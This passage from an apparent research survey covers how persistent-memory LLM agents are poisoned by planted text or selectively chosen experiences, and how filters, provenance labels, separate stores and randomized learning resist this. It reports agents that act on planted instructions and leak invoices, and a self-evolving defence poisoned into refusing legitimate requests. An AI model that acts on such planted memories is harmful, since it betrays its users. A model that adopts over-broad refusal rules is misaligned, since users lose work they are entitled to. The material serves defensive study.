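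This protection depends on the training run succeeding. Two of the eight runs with Advantage Alignment ended in greedy play. Three further runs on Olmo 3, a model from another family, all broke down and produced garbled output. A designer should therefore test each trained agent before freezing it instead of relying on the method's average results.

A robust fixed policy can still suit a particular counterpart poorly. *Scaling Inference-Time Computation via Opponent Simulation* (2026) points out that a policy built to withstand any opponent can be far too cautious in repeated negotiations. A purchasing agent that treats every supplier as a possible cheat will keep paying for inspections and refusing advance payment, even after years of honest dealing.

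## Deciding what persistent memory may carry forward

An agent with frozen weights can still learn which suppliers to trust if it keeps notes between sessions. This persistent memory restores some of the flexibility that freezing removes. But a counterpart who influences today's notes can also affect the agent's decisions weeks later, when that counterpart is no longer involved.

### How one contact becomes lasting influence

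An agent with persistent memory works in a cycle. Before each task, it searches its memory for records related to the request and adds them to its context. It then carries out the task and writes new records about what happened. Yang, Bullwinkel and colleagues (2026), in *MemoryDojo*, describe this cycle with two equations:

cₜ = ρ(Mₜ₋₁, xₜ)

Mₜ = U(Mₜ₋₁, τₜ)

Here xₜ is the request in session t, cₜ is what the search ρ retrieves for it, τₜ is everything that happens in the session, and U is the process that updates the memory M. The model's weights never change, but anything in τₜ can enter M and be retrieved in a later session. Records can also multiply, because if the agent acts on one, the action becomes part of the new session, and the agent may write it down again.

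Suppose an email falsely implies that a user wants copies of all invoices sent to a certain address. If an agent without memory believes the email, it leaks one invoice, but an agent with memory may store the claim as a preference and leak every invoice from then on.

How easily this happens depends on when the agent writes to memory and reads from it. In *From Untrusted Input to Trusted Memory*, Dash, Ge and colleagues (2026) identify four occasions when an agent may write to memory: following an explicit request to remember something, following a standing instruction to save whatever seems useful, summarizing a conversation that has grown too long, and turning a finished task into a reusable procedure. In all but the first, the model decides what to store.

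The MPBench benchmark contains 3,240 attacks hidden in material such as documents and emails. In tests on two agent systems with the same underlying model, a harmful instruction reached memory in 34% of cases on OpenClaw and 67% on Hermes. Once there, it influenced a follow-up session 17% of the time on OpenClaw and 65% on Hermes. Hermes saves information more freely and loads its memory at the start of every session, while OpenClaw retrieves memories only when the agent calls a search tool. Hermes's approach is useful on long tasks, so a designer who copies OpenClaw's gives up some of the benefit of memory.

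### Planted content and selected experience

A counterpart can plant content in the agent's memory by getting it to store a false fact or an instruction that looks like the user's own preference. It can also choose what the agent experiences, and so influence what the agent records even when every record is true.

The dishonest supplier that delivered 22 orders in full before cheating was selecting what the agent experienced, and every line in the agent's delivery log was accurate. If an honest supplier accidentally falls short on 1% of its orders, it has a 0.99²², or about 80%, chance of delivering 22 full orders in a row. A supplier building trust in order to cheat later would do so every time. The perfect record is therefore weak evidence that the supplier plans to cheat, but an agent that judges suppliers by their average will treat it as evidence of honesty.

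Selecting what an agent experiences becomes manipulation when the counterpart doing the selecting profits by changing its own behaviour after the agent has drawn the wrong lesson. A planted lie isn't necessarily manipulation in the strict sense.

Most research on agent memory concerns planted content, and even a small amount of it can do great damage. In *Utility Under Attack*, Karunanidhi (2026) added plain false statements to the memory of an assistant that answered questions about past conversations. The statements contained no instructions or hidden triggers, and a model had written them in a single pass. They made up 1.2% of the stored material, but accuracy fell from 85% to 30%. The attacker knew the questions in advance and worded the false statements to resemble them, so the assistant's memory search kept retrieving those statements.

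### One planted observation over many sessions

MemoryDojo measures how long a single planted text keeps affecting an agent. It contains 155 sequences of tasks in office work, travel, banking and workplace messaging. The attacker adds one text to the result of one tool call and does nothing more. Yang and colleagues ran the sequences with five memory systems that organize records differently, for example as linked notes or a graph of facts.

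The table shows the share of runs in which the planted text affected at least one later task. It covers the 93 sequences that stay within one kind of work, with OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Luna as the agent. For the last column, another model had repeatedly revised the planted text using feedback from practice runs.

| Memory system | Original text | Optimized text |
|---|---|---|
| A-MEM | 46% | 71% |
| Memora | 39% | 67% |
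| Graphiti | 25% | 30% |
| Letta | 17% | 51% |
| Mem0 | 15% | 40% |

The systems differed at several points in the cycle. Mem0 extracts short facts from each session instead of keeping the whole text, and some form of the original planted text entered its memory in only 61% of runs, compared with at least 98% for the others. Graphiti nearly always stored the text but retrieved it in only a third of later tasks, because its search returns facts about relationships and often omitted the planted instruction. Even after retrieval, the agent acted on the original text no more than about a quarter of the time. Optimizing the text raised this share for every system, including from 24% to 64% for Letta.

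A memory full of ordinary material gives some protection. In another set of runs, which mixed all four kinds of work, the researchers first filled the memory with about 50 harmless conversations. The planted text then competed with many more records for a place in the agent's context, and it affected a smaller share of later tasks on every system. Letta retrieved it in 8% of later tasks instead of 56%, and none of those tasks went wrong. On Memora, it affected only 5% of later tasks, but 45% of runs still contained at least one affected task.

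An agent is therefore probably most vulnerable when it is new and has few memories. But a long history does not reliably protect it, since Karunanidhi's false statements caused damage even though they made up barely one in eighty records.

### What is known about selected experience

In *SkillPoison*, Zhang, He and colleagues (2026) studied agents that distil successful tasks into reusable skills. The attacker could choose which genuine successes an agent learned from and attach notes crediting one behaviour for the success, but could not alter what the agent had done or whether it had succeeded. The behaviour was right for those tasks and harmful elsewhere, but the agents learned to use it generally. The attack succeeded 96% of the time, although every experience passed verification.

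Few counterparts could choose among an agent's successes like this. *OEP* (Wang, Lou and colleagues, 2026) tested an attacker with only an ordinary user's access. The attacker submitted unusual problems with correct solutions, using methods that would fail on normal problems, and warned that any other method could cause disasters. A GPT-4o agent that reflected on these cases turned them into general rules, and its accuracy on school mathematics fell from 91% to 40%.

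The warnings mattered more than the cases. Across three kinds of task, the attack succeeded 10% to 18% of the time with correct problems and solutions alone, and 52% to 72% of the time with the warnings added. Mixing in ordinary cases weakened the attack. Because the warnings described imagined disasters, these results are only weak evidence that true but unrepresentative cases are enough to mislead an agent. The same doubt applies to Zhang and colleagues' notes, which also stated the conclusions the agent should draw.

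Neither experiment was a repeated game in which a counterpart profits from what it has taught the agent. Nobody appears to have published a test that combines such a game with persistent memory and a counterpart that selects what the agent experiences. But work on opponent shaping has shown that a counterpart can influence a learner without lying to it. In ShapeLLM, the shaper chose its moves, and the learner updated its weights on an accurate record of them. It is still unknown how well this strategy works when the agent learns from written notes instead of weight updates.

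*Learning to Lie* (2025) describes an AI team member that tries to harm its team in a trivia game. After each round, the other members decide how much influence each member should have, based on who has been right so far. The attacker times its right and wrong answers according to how its teammates adjust its influence. This harmed both teams of people and teams of language models, though the models received each member's record in their prompts and did not have to store it.

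In Liu, Li and colleagues' *The Memory Curse* (2026), pairs and trios of language models played repeated games of up to 500 rounds. In one experiment, replacing the visible history with invented cooperative rounds, while keeping the prompt the same length, restored much of the lost cooperation. Although no player was trying to exploit another and the replacement history was false, the result shows that the contents of the record can strongly affect how a model plays next. A counterpart that selects an agent's experience would rely on this effect.

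### Filtering what the agent writes

The most obvious defence is to screen each record before storing it. This works best when the text contains an explicit command. Dash and colleagues tested four existing detectors, and the best caught 84% of attacks with recognizable commands or similar signals but only 43% of those that looked like ordinary facts, past successes or procedures. The best detector also flagged 1% of harmless inputs. Another flagged more than half of the harmless inputs and caught only 23% of the attacks. Retraining on examples of memory attacks helped two detectors somewhat and made the best one slightly worse.

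Karunanidhi's four-stage filter rejected none of the 360 false statements, though it caught 83% of hidden instructions in a separate test. The wording of a false statement doesn't distinguish it from a true one. To reject a stored note that gives the wrong number of music playlists, a filter would need access to the right number, and an agent with that access wouldn't need the note.

*MemPoison* (2026) also points out that a write filter must accept or reject each record before it is clear which others the agent will later retrieve alongside it. Notes that are harmless separately may be harmful together. Other filters can be compared with the paper's control, which rejects every update and so stops all poisoning but leaves the agent with no new memories.

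Screening at retrieval avoids the timing problem but still depends on wording. *SMSR* (2026) proves that no fixed filter that considers only content can guarantee safety against an attacker with unlimited opportunities to adapt. The proof assumes that such an attacker can always find fluent text that is close enough to the expected question to pass the filter but still misleads the model. It does not show how often a real attacker would succeed.

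In ordinary use, filters seem to add few tokens and do little harm to accuracy, but averages can hide mistakes. *The Price of Safety* (Bhowmik, 2026) tested four defences on five long, attack-free conversations. In one defence, the agent's own model screened each message before storage, blocking 0.4% of them and using 1.5% more tokens. In another, the same model screened memories at retrieval, discarding 2.2% of those it judged and using 3% more tokens. Neither screen caused a detectable loss of accuracy, although the experiment could have missed a loss of two or three percentage points.

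The retrieval screen nevertheless withheld at least one memory for 15% of questions, and a blind audit found only 2 of 50 sampled removals justified. Accuracy probably held up because the agent retrieved ten memories per question and could often do without one. The model judged each memory without access to the question or the memory's source. *When Agents Remember Too Much* (2026) proposes a screen that uses both and keeps a stored instruction only if it came from a trusted source.

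### Using provenance to rank memories

A defence that uses provenance, a record of where each piece of information came from, need not rely on wording alone. It can, for example, rank trusted memories above untrusted ones in a search. Karunanidhi's system scored each memory by adding points for similarity to the question and for a trusted source. With the original settings, the points for a trusted source could offset a similarity gap of at most 0.175. The false statements had gained 0.32 in similarity by imitating the question, so the defence made no measurable difference.

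Increasing the weight on provenance helped but, worryingly, it did so by excluding nearly all untrusted memories. The penalty for an untrusted source rose to 0.245 points, while a perfect match to the question could earn only 0.45. In a test where most untrusted material was harmless but the answers came from trusted sources, accuracy rose from 32% to 70%. When the answers came from untrusted sources, the ranking excluded every necessary memory for all 120 questions, and accuracy was 4%.

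A purchasing agent with that setting would ignore everything a supplier wrote, including a genuine notice that a factory had closed. Karunanidhi suggests limiting how many untrusted memories can enter the context instead of lowering their scores, but has not built such a system.

### Limiting what a memory may authorize

Provenance can also restrict what the agent may do with a memory without preventing the agent from reading it. *Securing LLM-Agent Long-Term Memory Against Poisoning* (Louck, 2026) takes this approach with a system called TMA-NM. When the agent writes a record, a monitor outside the model labels it according to the channel the information came through. Information from the user or a trusted tool may justify consequential actions such as payments. The agent's own notes may inform its answers. Information from outside sources cannot justify any consequential action by itself.

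Suppose the purchasing agent reads on a web page that a supplier has changed its bank account. It can store this and mention it to the user. But if it later tries to pay the new account, the monitor blocks the payment unless two independent trusted sources, such as the company's supplier register and the bank, confirm the account number, or the user approves that specific payment. The user's approval works once and becomes invalid if the account or the amount changes.

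The labels also stay with information when it is reworded or passed on. Attackers can try to hide a claim's origin by having the agent summarize it, getting a trusted tool to repeat it, or planting several copies that seem to confirm one another. In TMA-NM, a summary of an untrusted page remains untrusted, and so does a trusted tool's output if its input was untrusted. Copies of the same untrusted claim never count as confirmation.

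Louck compared TMA-NM with other defences on eight language models. One of these defences scored memories by how trustworthy they looked, and another followed the recorded links from each memory to its sources. The table gives the percentage of cases in which an attack succeeded or a legitimate action went ahead without the user's approval.

| Defence | Direct attacks | Attacks that hid their origin | Legitimate actions with confirmation from trusted sources | Legitimate actions without it |
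|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 84 | 68 | 100 | 100 |
| Content scoring | 0 | 68 | 100 | 100 |
| Source links | 0 | 47 | 100 | 0 |
| TMA-NM | 0 | 0 | 100 | 0 |

TMA-NM also stopped every attack in a further 4,032 runs. Its check takes about a millionth of a second because it doesn't call a model. When Louck removed the origin labels, attacks succeeded as often as with no defence. When Louck instead removed only the option of confirmation by trusted sources, attacks still failed, but success on legitimate tasks fell from 96% to 77%.

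The last column of the table shows the main drawback. A legitimate action based on outside information needs the user's approval unless two trusted sources confirm it. Louck notes that nobody has measured how often two such sources exist. For a small company dealing with a new supplier, there may be none.

The guarantee also depends on correct labels, truly independent sources, and an approval channel the attacker doesn't control. When Louck simulated an attacker that had compromised two independent sources, 67% of attacks succeeded. Requiring three sources stopped these attacks, but would send more legitimate actions to the user for approval. Louck checked the design mechanically on a small model of the system and extended the argument to larger ones partly by hand. The monitor must also identify which memory supplied the account number in a payment, which is harder if the agent pieced the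 number together from several places.

TMA-NM protects an agent's actions but not its answers, so a false review in memory can still lead the agent to recommend the wrong product, though not to buy it. *Memory Provenance Laundering in LLM Agents* (2026) describes a similar design, which also bases a memory's authority on the platform's own records rather than the wording of a summary.

### Why provenance doesn't stop selected experience

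When the dishonest supplier delivers its 22 full orders, the company's own warehouse system, a trusted source, records them. The label is correct, and the finance department's records would confirm every delivery. TMA-NM would let the agent use this history to justify skipping inspections, because nothing in it came from an untrusted source and provenance doesn't show who arranged for the recorded events to happen.

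Checking for truth fails for the same reason. In Wang and colleagues' experiment, an auditing model looked for false, harmful or illogical content in both the users' messages and the stored memories. It reduced the success rates of four other attacks to below 15%, but the attack Wang and colleagues designed still succeeded 40% of the time.

A more promising approach is to control how far the agent generalizes. An agent could use the note "this supplier is reliable" to justify almost any order. If the note instead records that the supplier filled 22 orders in full, all worth less than €500 and all counted on arrival, the agent has no basis for trusting it with a €50,000 order that nobody will count. The supplier would then have to behave well on large orders to earn trust on them, which makes cheating less profitable. But the agent would also have to inspect an honest supplier's first large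 orders, and its notes would be longer and harder to search.

Wang and colleagues propose that an agent look for a wider range of cases before turning an experience into a rule. This suits mathematics, where the agent can find ordinary problems to test the rule on. It is harder with a supplier, because the agent can learn how the supplier behaves without inspections only by skipping at least some of them.

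### Separate stores, expiry and review

Separate memory stores keep one supplier from influencing how the agent treats another. They would also have blocked some of the spread in MemoryDojo, where text aimed at one kind of work sometimes affected another. But with separate stores, the agent cannot apply what it learns from one counterpart to others.

*From Player to Master* (2026) gives a rough measure of how much those lessons help. In a form of poker, an agent that had played five games against a different opponent scored 3.26 over the next five. An agent that started with an empty memory scored 2.03, and one that kept no memory scored −1.36. More than a third of the experienced agent's score came from what it had learned elsewhere, although its opponents weren't trying to mislead it. A designer can keep part of this benefit by sharing general knowledge across counterparts, such as how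 to negotiate delivery terms, while keeping judgements about whom to trust separate. However, every counterpart can still influence what is in the shared store.

Expiry dates limit how long a bad record can do harm, but only if copies expire too. With A-MEM and the optimized text, 63% of the retrievals of planted material included copies written after the original. Deleting the original on schedule would have left those copies in place. A copy should therefore inherit its source's expiry date, and using a record should not delay its expiry.

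Forgetting can improve cooperation. In Liu and colleagues' prisoner's dilemma, GPT-OSS-20B cooperated in 92% of rounds when it could see the last two rounds, and in 21% when it could see the last 80. Longer histories reduced cooperation in 18 of the 28 combinations of model and game, apparently because old defections remained visible and kept provoking retaliation. But with no history, models in two of the games hardly cooperated. A cheat can also exploit a short memory by waiting until the agent has forgotten the last offence. One compromise is to let routine details expire quickly and keep verified breaches of contract for longer.

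Asking the user to review new memories works well for claims about the user, who will know whether they asked for invoices to go to a new address. It is less useful for facts about the outside world, and it can't reveal that a manipulator has selected what the agent experiences, because every entry the user sees would be true. Frequent requests also take up the time the agent is supposed to save. A designer could reserve review for records that would change a payment, a permission or a standing preference, and let the agent store everything else without asking.

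### When a defence learns the wrong lesson

Some defences themselves use memory. Self-Evolving Defense (SED) examines an agent's past actions and, when it finds a successful attack, writes a security rule to prevent similar ones. *Poisoning Self-Evolving Security Policies in LLM Agents* (Noor and Jiang, 2026) showed that an attacker can use this process to make an agent refuse legitimate work.

The attacker hid an instruction in outside content that led the agent to add a stranger to a private channel. SED recognized the harm, but often wrote a rule against adding people in general, rather than against adding them at the request of an untrusted source. After this single episode, the agent completed 18 of 50 legitimate requests to add or invite people, down from all 50. It still did unrelated tasks perfectly and blocked all 60 repetitions of the original attack, so an evaluator who measured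 only blocked attacks would have concluded that the defence was working.

This is close to selected experience, because the attack really happened and SED drew too broad a lesson from it. Noor and Jiang tried five more direct methods, including forged evidence and floods of extra memories, but none corrupted the rules. The attack also works only if the agent follows the hidden instruction. Three of the five models they considered resisted it, so SED had nothing to learn from. But SED sometimes mistook legitimate actions for harmful ones and wrote restrictive rules with no attacker present, so even resistant models may not be entirely safe from overly restrictive rules.

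Noor and Jiang tested two remedies in a second batch of runs. Without either remedy, the agent completed 52% of legitimate requests after the attack. Showing SED a similar but harmless request when it wrote the rule raised this to 82%. Testing each new rule on automatically generated legitimate requests, and narrowing it if it blocked them, raised the baseline to 88%. On another model, the harmless example worked better, with 72% of legitimate requests completed, compared with 60% for rule testing. No attacks succeeded with either remedy, but neither restored full performance. In some of the remaining failures, the rule contained the right exception, but the agent still refused because the request looked too much like the attack.

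## Concealing or randomizing how the agent learns

The dishonest supplier in the earlier example sends 22 full orders because it knows the purchasing agent will then stop counting deliveries. If it didn't know this, it would have to behave well for longer or risk being caught early. A designer might therefore hide how the agent learns or randomize part of it.

### What a designer can hide

A supplier could use several kinds of information about the agent. The agent's payoffs, such as what a late delivery costs the company, determine which response it will prefer. Its update rule, such as a running average, determines how experience changes its behaviour. The rule's settings include the weight on each new delivery and the score at which the agent stops counting. A supplier that knows when the developer collects logs for fine-tuning can behave well just beforehand.

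Knowing a learner's update rule can make a shaper's planning much simpler. *On the Power of Deception in Repeated Games* (2026) studies shapers facing learners with count-based rules, under which the learner's next move depends only on how often the shaper has played each action. If the shaper also knows the learner's payoffs, it can predict that move by counting its own past actions.

Hiding when a learner updates gives only limited protection. *Scaling Opponent Shaping to High Dimensional Games* points out that when a learner stops updating, the shaper does best to exploit the learner's now-fixed policy.

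### When the shaper doesn't know the payoffs

A shaper that knows the learner's payoffs can secure its Stackelberg value against any learner with low regret. *Learning to Steer Learners in Games* (Zhang, Ma and Mazumdar, 2025) proves that this is not always possible when the payoffs are secret. The proof uses two learners with different preferences, and the shaper doesn't know which one it faces. The shaper chooses Up or Down, and the learner chooses Left or Right.

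| Outcome | Shaper | Right-only learner | Matching learner |
|---|---|---|---|
| Up, Left | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Up, Right | 0 | 0.1 | 0 |
| Down, Left | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Down, Right | 0.1 | 1 | 1 |

The Right-only learner does better with Right whatever the shaper does, so the shaper's best fixed strategy is Down, which earns it 0.1. The matching learner prefers Left if the shaper plays Up at least half the time. The shaper can earn 0.5 on average by playing Up exactly half the time.

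The matching learner can avoid this by pretending to be the Right-only learner and playing Right every round. A shaper that reaches its Stackelberg value against a Right-only learner must play Down almost all the time. The shaper sees the same moves from the matching learner, so it also plays Down against that learner and earns 0.1 instead of 0.5. The matching learner gets 1 per round instead of 0.5.

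Always playing Right would be a poor rule against a shaper that kept playing Up. The learner in the proof therefore counts how many times the shaper has played Up, and switches permanently to an ordinary low-regret rule once the count exceeds a threshold. The threshold grows more slowly than the length of the match, which keeps the learner's regret low against every shaper.

The theorem shows that for each shaper strategy, there is a low-regret learner that keeps the shaper from securing its Stackelberg value in both games. However, the learner's allowance depends on how quickly that particular shaper settles on Down, so the designer would have to know the shaper's strategy in advance. No single low-regret learner works against every shaper in this example, because a shaper that plays Up slightly more than half the time from the start will earn nearly 0.5 from any matching learner with low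 regret.

That shaper is guessing, but it risks little. If it actually faces a Right-only learner, it earns about 0.05 instead of 0.1, whereas playing Down against a matching learner that pretends gives up 0.4. Secrecy therefore stops the shaper from guaranteeing itself the best result in both games, but the shaper may still gain on average by guessing.

A learning rule with low swap regret keeps a shaper from earning more than its Stackelberg value, but successfully hiding the agent's payoffs can keep the shaper's earnings well below that value.

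### How a shaper infers the payoffs

Once the shaper knows what type of update rule the learner uses, it can often work out the payoffs from the learner's behaviour. Zhang and colleagues show that the shaper only needs to know which mixtures of its own actions make the learner prefer each reply, not the exact payoffs. Doubling all the learner's payoffs, for example, would not change which replies it prefers.

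One of their methods applies to a learner with two actions that always shifts towards the better reply to the shaper's last move. In the leader and follower game from the introduction, the follower prefers Right when the leader plays Up with a probability below 2/3. A leader that doesn't know this can search for the switching point by repeatedly halving the range:

| Probability of Up | Follower shifts towards | Remaining range |
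|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | Right | 0.5 to 1 |
| 0.75 | Left | 0.5 to 0.75 |
| 0.625 | Right | 0.625 to 0.75 |
| 0.6875 | Left | 0.625 to 0.6875 |

After ten such rounds, the leader knows the switching point to within about 0.001. It then chooses a probability slightly below that point so that the follower prefers Right. At 0.65, the leader earns 3.65 per round, almost as much as its Stackelberg value of 3.67. The method assumes that each side can see the other's probabilities. A real shaper would have to estimate them from individual actions, which takes longer.

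The leader must also choose a safety margin. A wider margin lowers its payoff in every round. With a narrow margin, the follower loses little by playing Left, so a low-regret rule may take a long time to settle on Right. If the follower's total regret is 100 over 10,000 rounds, the leader earns about 0.1 less per round than its Stackelberg value with the best margin, ignoring constant factors.

The other method covers a family of rules that includes a form of multiplicative weights. Under that rule, each round multiplies the odds of one action against another by (1 + η) raised to the power of the difference in their payoffs. If η is 0.1 and the odds of Left against Right rise from 1 to 1.049 after one round, Left's payoff against the shaper's move must have been 0.5 higher than Right's, since 1.1 to the power of 0.5 is 1.049. The shaper can test each of its own actions this way.

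Zhang and colleagues assume that the shaper knows the learning rate η. If the learner uses multiplicative weights, hiding a constant η would not stop the shaper from learning which replies the learner prefers, because a wrong guess at η multiplies every estimated payoff difference by the same factor.

The learner could add random noise to its updates, but the shaper can repeat each test and average the results. Under Zhang and colleagues' bound, doubling the noise quadruples the number of tests the shaper needs. The noise also makes the learner's own choices worse.

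### How long this takes

Inferring a learner's payoffs is slow when the learner weights its whole history equally. Brown and colleagues show this with games that give the learner extra, safe actions. The learner prefers these actions while the shaper's past play is mixed, so the shaper learns nothing from them about its other preferences. To see the learner's best reply to a new action, the shaper must play that action until it dominates the history.

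For example, suppose the new action must make up 90% of the history. If the first test takes 10 rounds, the second must continue until round 100 and the third until round 1,000. Testing ten actions would take 10 billion rounds. Against a learner with low swap regret, the shaper only has to play each action for a moderately long stretch. The shaper can also quickly learn the preferences of learners that forget old experience, such as those using online gradient descent.

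A rule with low swap regret prevents manipulation but can reveal the agent's payoffs sooner. Multiplicative weights can hide the payoffs for longer, but if the payoffs leak, a shaper can exploit the agent with a plan like the two-phase one described earlier.

A shaper can also save time by looking for a strategy that no small adjustment would improve, rather than the best strategy overall. In *Learning Local Stackelberg Equilibria from Repeated Interactions with a Learning Agent* (Ananthakrishnan, Dagan and Yang, 2025), the shaper gradually adjusts its average behaviour and watches how the learner's reply changes until it finds such a strategy. Under some technical assumptions, the time this takes grows only polynomially with the size of the game, but exponentially with the required accuracy. The shaper may miss a better strategy that differs greatly from its current one, though no such strategy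 exists in a widely studied class of security games.

### Whether planning is too hard for the shaper

Even a shaper that knows the payoffs and the update rule still has to find a profitable sequence of moves, which can be computationally hard. In *Computational Intractability of Strategizing against Online Learners*, Assos, Dagan and Rajaraman (2025) prove that, unless P = NP, no efficient algorithm can always find a sequence whose average payoff against multiplicative weights is within a certain constant of the best possible. Their proof turns a version of the travelling salesman problem into a game in which each of the shaper's actions represents a road between two cities and a good sequence of actions corresponds to a good tour.

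This result was much stronger than that of *Maximizing utility in multi-agent environments by anticipating the behavior of other learners* (2024), which showed that it is hard to tell whether a shaper can earn T or only T − 1 over T rounds. *The Complexity of Strategizing Against No-Regret Learners* (Su and Vlatakis-Gkaragkounis, 2026) extends the stronger result to many other rules that favour actions with the best record so far, and shows that the problem stays hard if the shaper may choose its moves at random.

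A designer can't rely on this difficulty for protection. The proofs use specially constructed games that grow with the length of the match. In zero-sum games, a shaper can come close to the best possible total payoff by playing its best reply to the learner's current probabilities each round. Assos and colleagues also list efficient methods for use against learners with very short memories and in several kinds of auctions and contracts.

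A shaper can also do harm without finding the best sequence. In the earlier game with Left, Mid and Right, it exploited the learner just by changing its action halfway through the match. Against a learner with low swap regret, the shaper's best long-run plan is a fixed strategy, which it can compute quickly if it knows the payoffs.

### Shapers that learn through contact

The main objection to concealment is that many shapers don't need a description of the learner. M-FOS and the shaper in ShapeLLM both learned to exploit others through trial and error. Zhang and colleagues' theorem doesn't rule this out, because practice against a particular learner gives the shaper the information the theorem assumes it lacks. For concealment to work against such a shaper, the designer must also limit how much the shaper can practise.

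Changing the agent's learning rule at random between episodes might make a shaper's practice less useful. Nobody appears to have tested this against a shaper trained to exploit the agent, but it may not be enough, because a shaper can practise against a mixture of opponents. Lee and colleagues trained DUOS against copies of itself, naive learners, fixed strategies and exploiters, and it could still exploit naive learners.

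A shaper may also be able to tell which learning rule an agent uses. The closest experiment is in *Learning to Steer Markovian Agents under Model Uncertainty*, where Huang, Thoma and colleagues (2024) trained a mediator to influence learning agents by paying them. Two agents played a stag hunt, and each update used a randomly drawn learning rate. The mediator didn't know whether the rate averaged 0.7 or 1.0. The mediator succeeded if the agents ended up very close to its goal after 500 updates.

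| Mediator's strategy | Success at 0.7 | Payments at 0.7 | Success at 1.0 | Payments at 1.0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Assumes 0.7 | 99% | 10.6 | 100% | 8.2 |
| Assumes 1.0 | 13% | 7.6 | 100% | 5.6 |
| Infers the rate | 87% | 10.5 | 99% | 6.1 |

When the mediator assumed the wrong rate, it either failed or had higher costs. But when it inferred the rate from the agents' behaviour, it did nearly as well as if it had known the rate from the start.

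In another experiment, ten agents each belonged to one of three types, giving 59,049 possible combinations. Two of the types learned more slowly when payments were high, which could prolong the payments. A mediator that chose its payments to tell the types apart identified the agents' types almost perfectly after 30 updates. With randomly chosen payments, this took more than 300 updates.

These results suggest that choosing randomly from a known list of rules delays a shaper rather than stopping it. Thirty updates are a small part of a 500-update interaction, but a similar delay could protect a purchasing agent for most of a fifty-order relationship. A real shaper might take longer than the mediator, which had a list of possible rules that included the right one and could observe the agents' learning rates. The mediator also steered agents with payments rather than trying to exploit them.

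Randomization also requires the counterpart to act before it sees the result of the draw. *On Randomized Algorithms in Online Strategic Classification* (2026) uses this timing to distinguish two models of decisions such as loan approvals. If a lender draws a new scoring formula each month and publishes it, applicants can tailor their applications to that formula. If the lender draws the formula after they apply, they have to allow for every possible formula.

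### Limiting influence with differential privacy

Differential privacy provides a guarantee that holds even if the counterpart knows the learning rule, as long as the random draws stay secret. Researchers developed it to publish statistics without revealing much about any one person. Applied to an agent, it requires that changing one past interaction can change the probability of any response by only a limited factor:

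P(response after one history) ≤ exp(ε) × P(response after the other history),

where the two histories differ in a single interaction and ε sets the strength of the protection.

With ε at 0.1, the factor is about 1.105. If the purchasing agent had a 10% chance of skipping an inspection, changing one delivery could raise that chance to about 11%. The factors multiply across deliveries, so changing ten from the same supplier could raise the chance by a factor of exp(1), or about 2.7, from 10% to 27%. Over fifty deliveries the factor reaches 148, so the guarantee no longer provides a useful limit.

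*Learning Optimal Reserve Price against Non-myopic Bidders* (Huang, Liu and Wang, 2018) applies techniques from differential privacy to repeated sales. A seller offers one item a day and sets the price that would have earned the most from past bids. Bidders who expect to return may drive the price almost to zero by bidding low.

Their solution limits what a low bid can gain and also makes it costly. The seller adds random noise when it learns from past bids, so one bid has little influence on later prices. It also sets a completely random price on a small share of days. Suppose it does this with probability q, choosing any price from 0 to 1 with equal likelihood. A bidder who understates the item's value by d misses a profitable purchase with probability qd on account of these random prices. The average profit missed is d/2, so the expected cost of the lie is

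qd²/2.

If q is 0.05, understating the value by 0.2 costs the bidder 0.001 on average. A bidder who could gain no more than that from lower future prices has no reason to lie by more than 0.2. The seller can tolerate smaller lies because they have little effect on which price looks best.

Ordinary differential privacy is not quite enough to limit the future gains. A single low bid can change the next price, which can change later bids, which can change prices again. The histories with and without that bid then differ in many interactions, while the definition compares histories that differ in only one. Huang, Liu and Wang prove that their way of adding noise satisfies a slightly stronger condition that covers these later changes.

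The protection slows learning. The seller needs on the order of 10,000 days to bring average regret down to 0.1, compared with about 100 days for a rule whose total regret grows with the square root of time. Both figures ignore constant and logarithmic factors, and the first also ignores a factor that depends on how patient the bidders are or how often they return.

The guarantee also requires bidders to value future gains less than present ones, or to take part on only a small fraction of days. It further requires that bidders not see the results of auctions they didn't join. If one patient bidder takes part every day, no algorithm can guarantee a useful result. The method therefore suits a marketplace with thousands of occasional buyers much better than a company that buys most of its parts from one supplier.

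### What secrecy and randomness cost

Differential privacy limits the influence of honest and dishonest behaviour alike, as does a cap on how much each delivery counts. If ε is 0.1, an agent with a 10% chance of inspecting the next delivery can raise that chance to only about 11% after one short delivery. The designer could let verified breaches trigger an immediate inspection, but the privacy guarantee would then not cover those responses.

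Random decisions are also harder to audit. Two suppliers with identical records may get different terms, and running the agent again may not reproduce either decision. The company can store the random draws for an auditor, but must keep them from suppliers while they could help predict future decisions. An evaluator who trains an exploiter has to cover every learning rule the agent might use, since success against one rule is weak evidence of success against the others.

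Honest counterparts may trust the agent less if they can't tell how it will respond. A supplier has more reason to pay for better packaging if it knows that a year of undamaged deliveries will bring larger orders. Secrecy about the learning rule weakens this incentive and makes it harder for the agent to commit to a policy that others can rely on. Keeping the agent's highest acceptable price secret does less damage, because a supplier doesn't need to know that price to see that reliable deliveries will bring larger orders.

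## Holding to a fair rule against an extortionate partner

An agent can follow a fair rule openly, rather than conceal how it responds, and keep to it even when giving way would earn more in the short term. This defence suits extortion, in which one party holds the other to a fixed, unfair share of the gains from cooperating. For example, a supplier might send about a third of its orders short even though the purchasing agent always pays on time, and send still less whenever the agent withholds payment. The supplier never has to state a threat, because an agent that considers only its own earnings will pay if that earns more than resisting.

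### How extortion works

In *Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma contains strategies that dominate any evolutionary opponent*, Press and Dyson (2012) showed that one player in the repeated prisoner's dilemma can enforce such a split alone. They called the rules that do this zero-determinant strategies, after the matrix calculation in their proof.

The usual payoffs are 5 for defecting alone, 3 each for mutual cooperation, 1 each for mutual defection and 0 for cooperating alone. The first two columns below show the rule one such extortioner follows with these payoffs. C stands for cooperating and D for defecting, with the extortioner's move first. A player's surplus is its payoff minus the 1 point it would get from mutual defection.

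| Last round | Chance of cooperating next | Change from last move | Extortioner's surplus − 3 × partner's surplus |
|---|---|---|---|
| CC | 11/13 | −4/26 | −4 |
| CD | 1/2 | −13/26 | −13 |
| DC | 7/26 | +7/26 | +7 |
| DD | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The third column gives the extortioner's chance of cooperating next minus its last move, counting cooperation as 1 and defection as 0. In every row, this change is 1/26 of the number in the last column. Over a long match, the changes must average zero, because the extortioner's rate of cooperation can't keep rising or falling. The last column must therefore average zero too, so the extortioner's surplus is three times its partner's, whatever the partner does. *The Evolution of Extortion in Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma Games* (Hilbe, Nowak and Sigmund, 2012) gives this proof.

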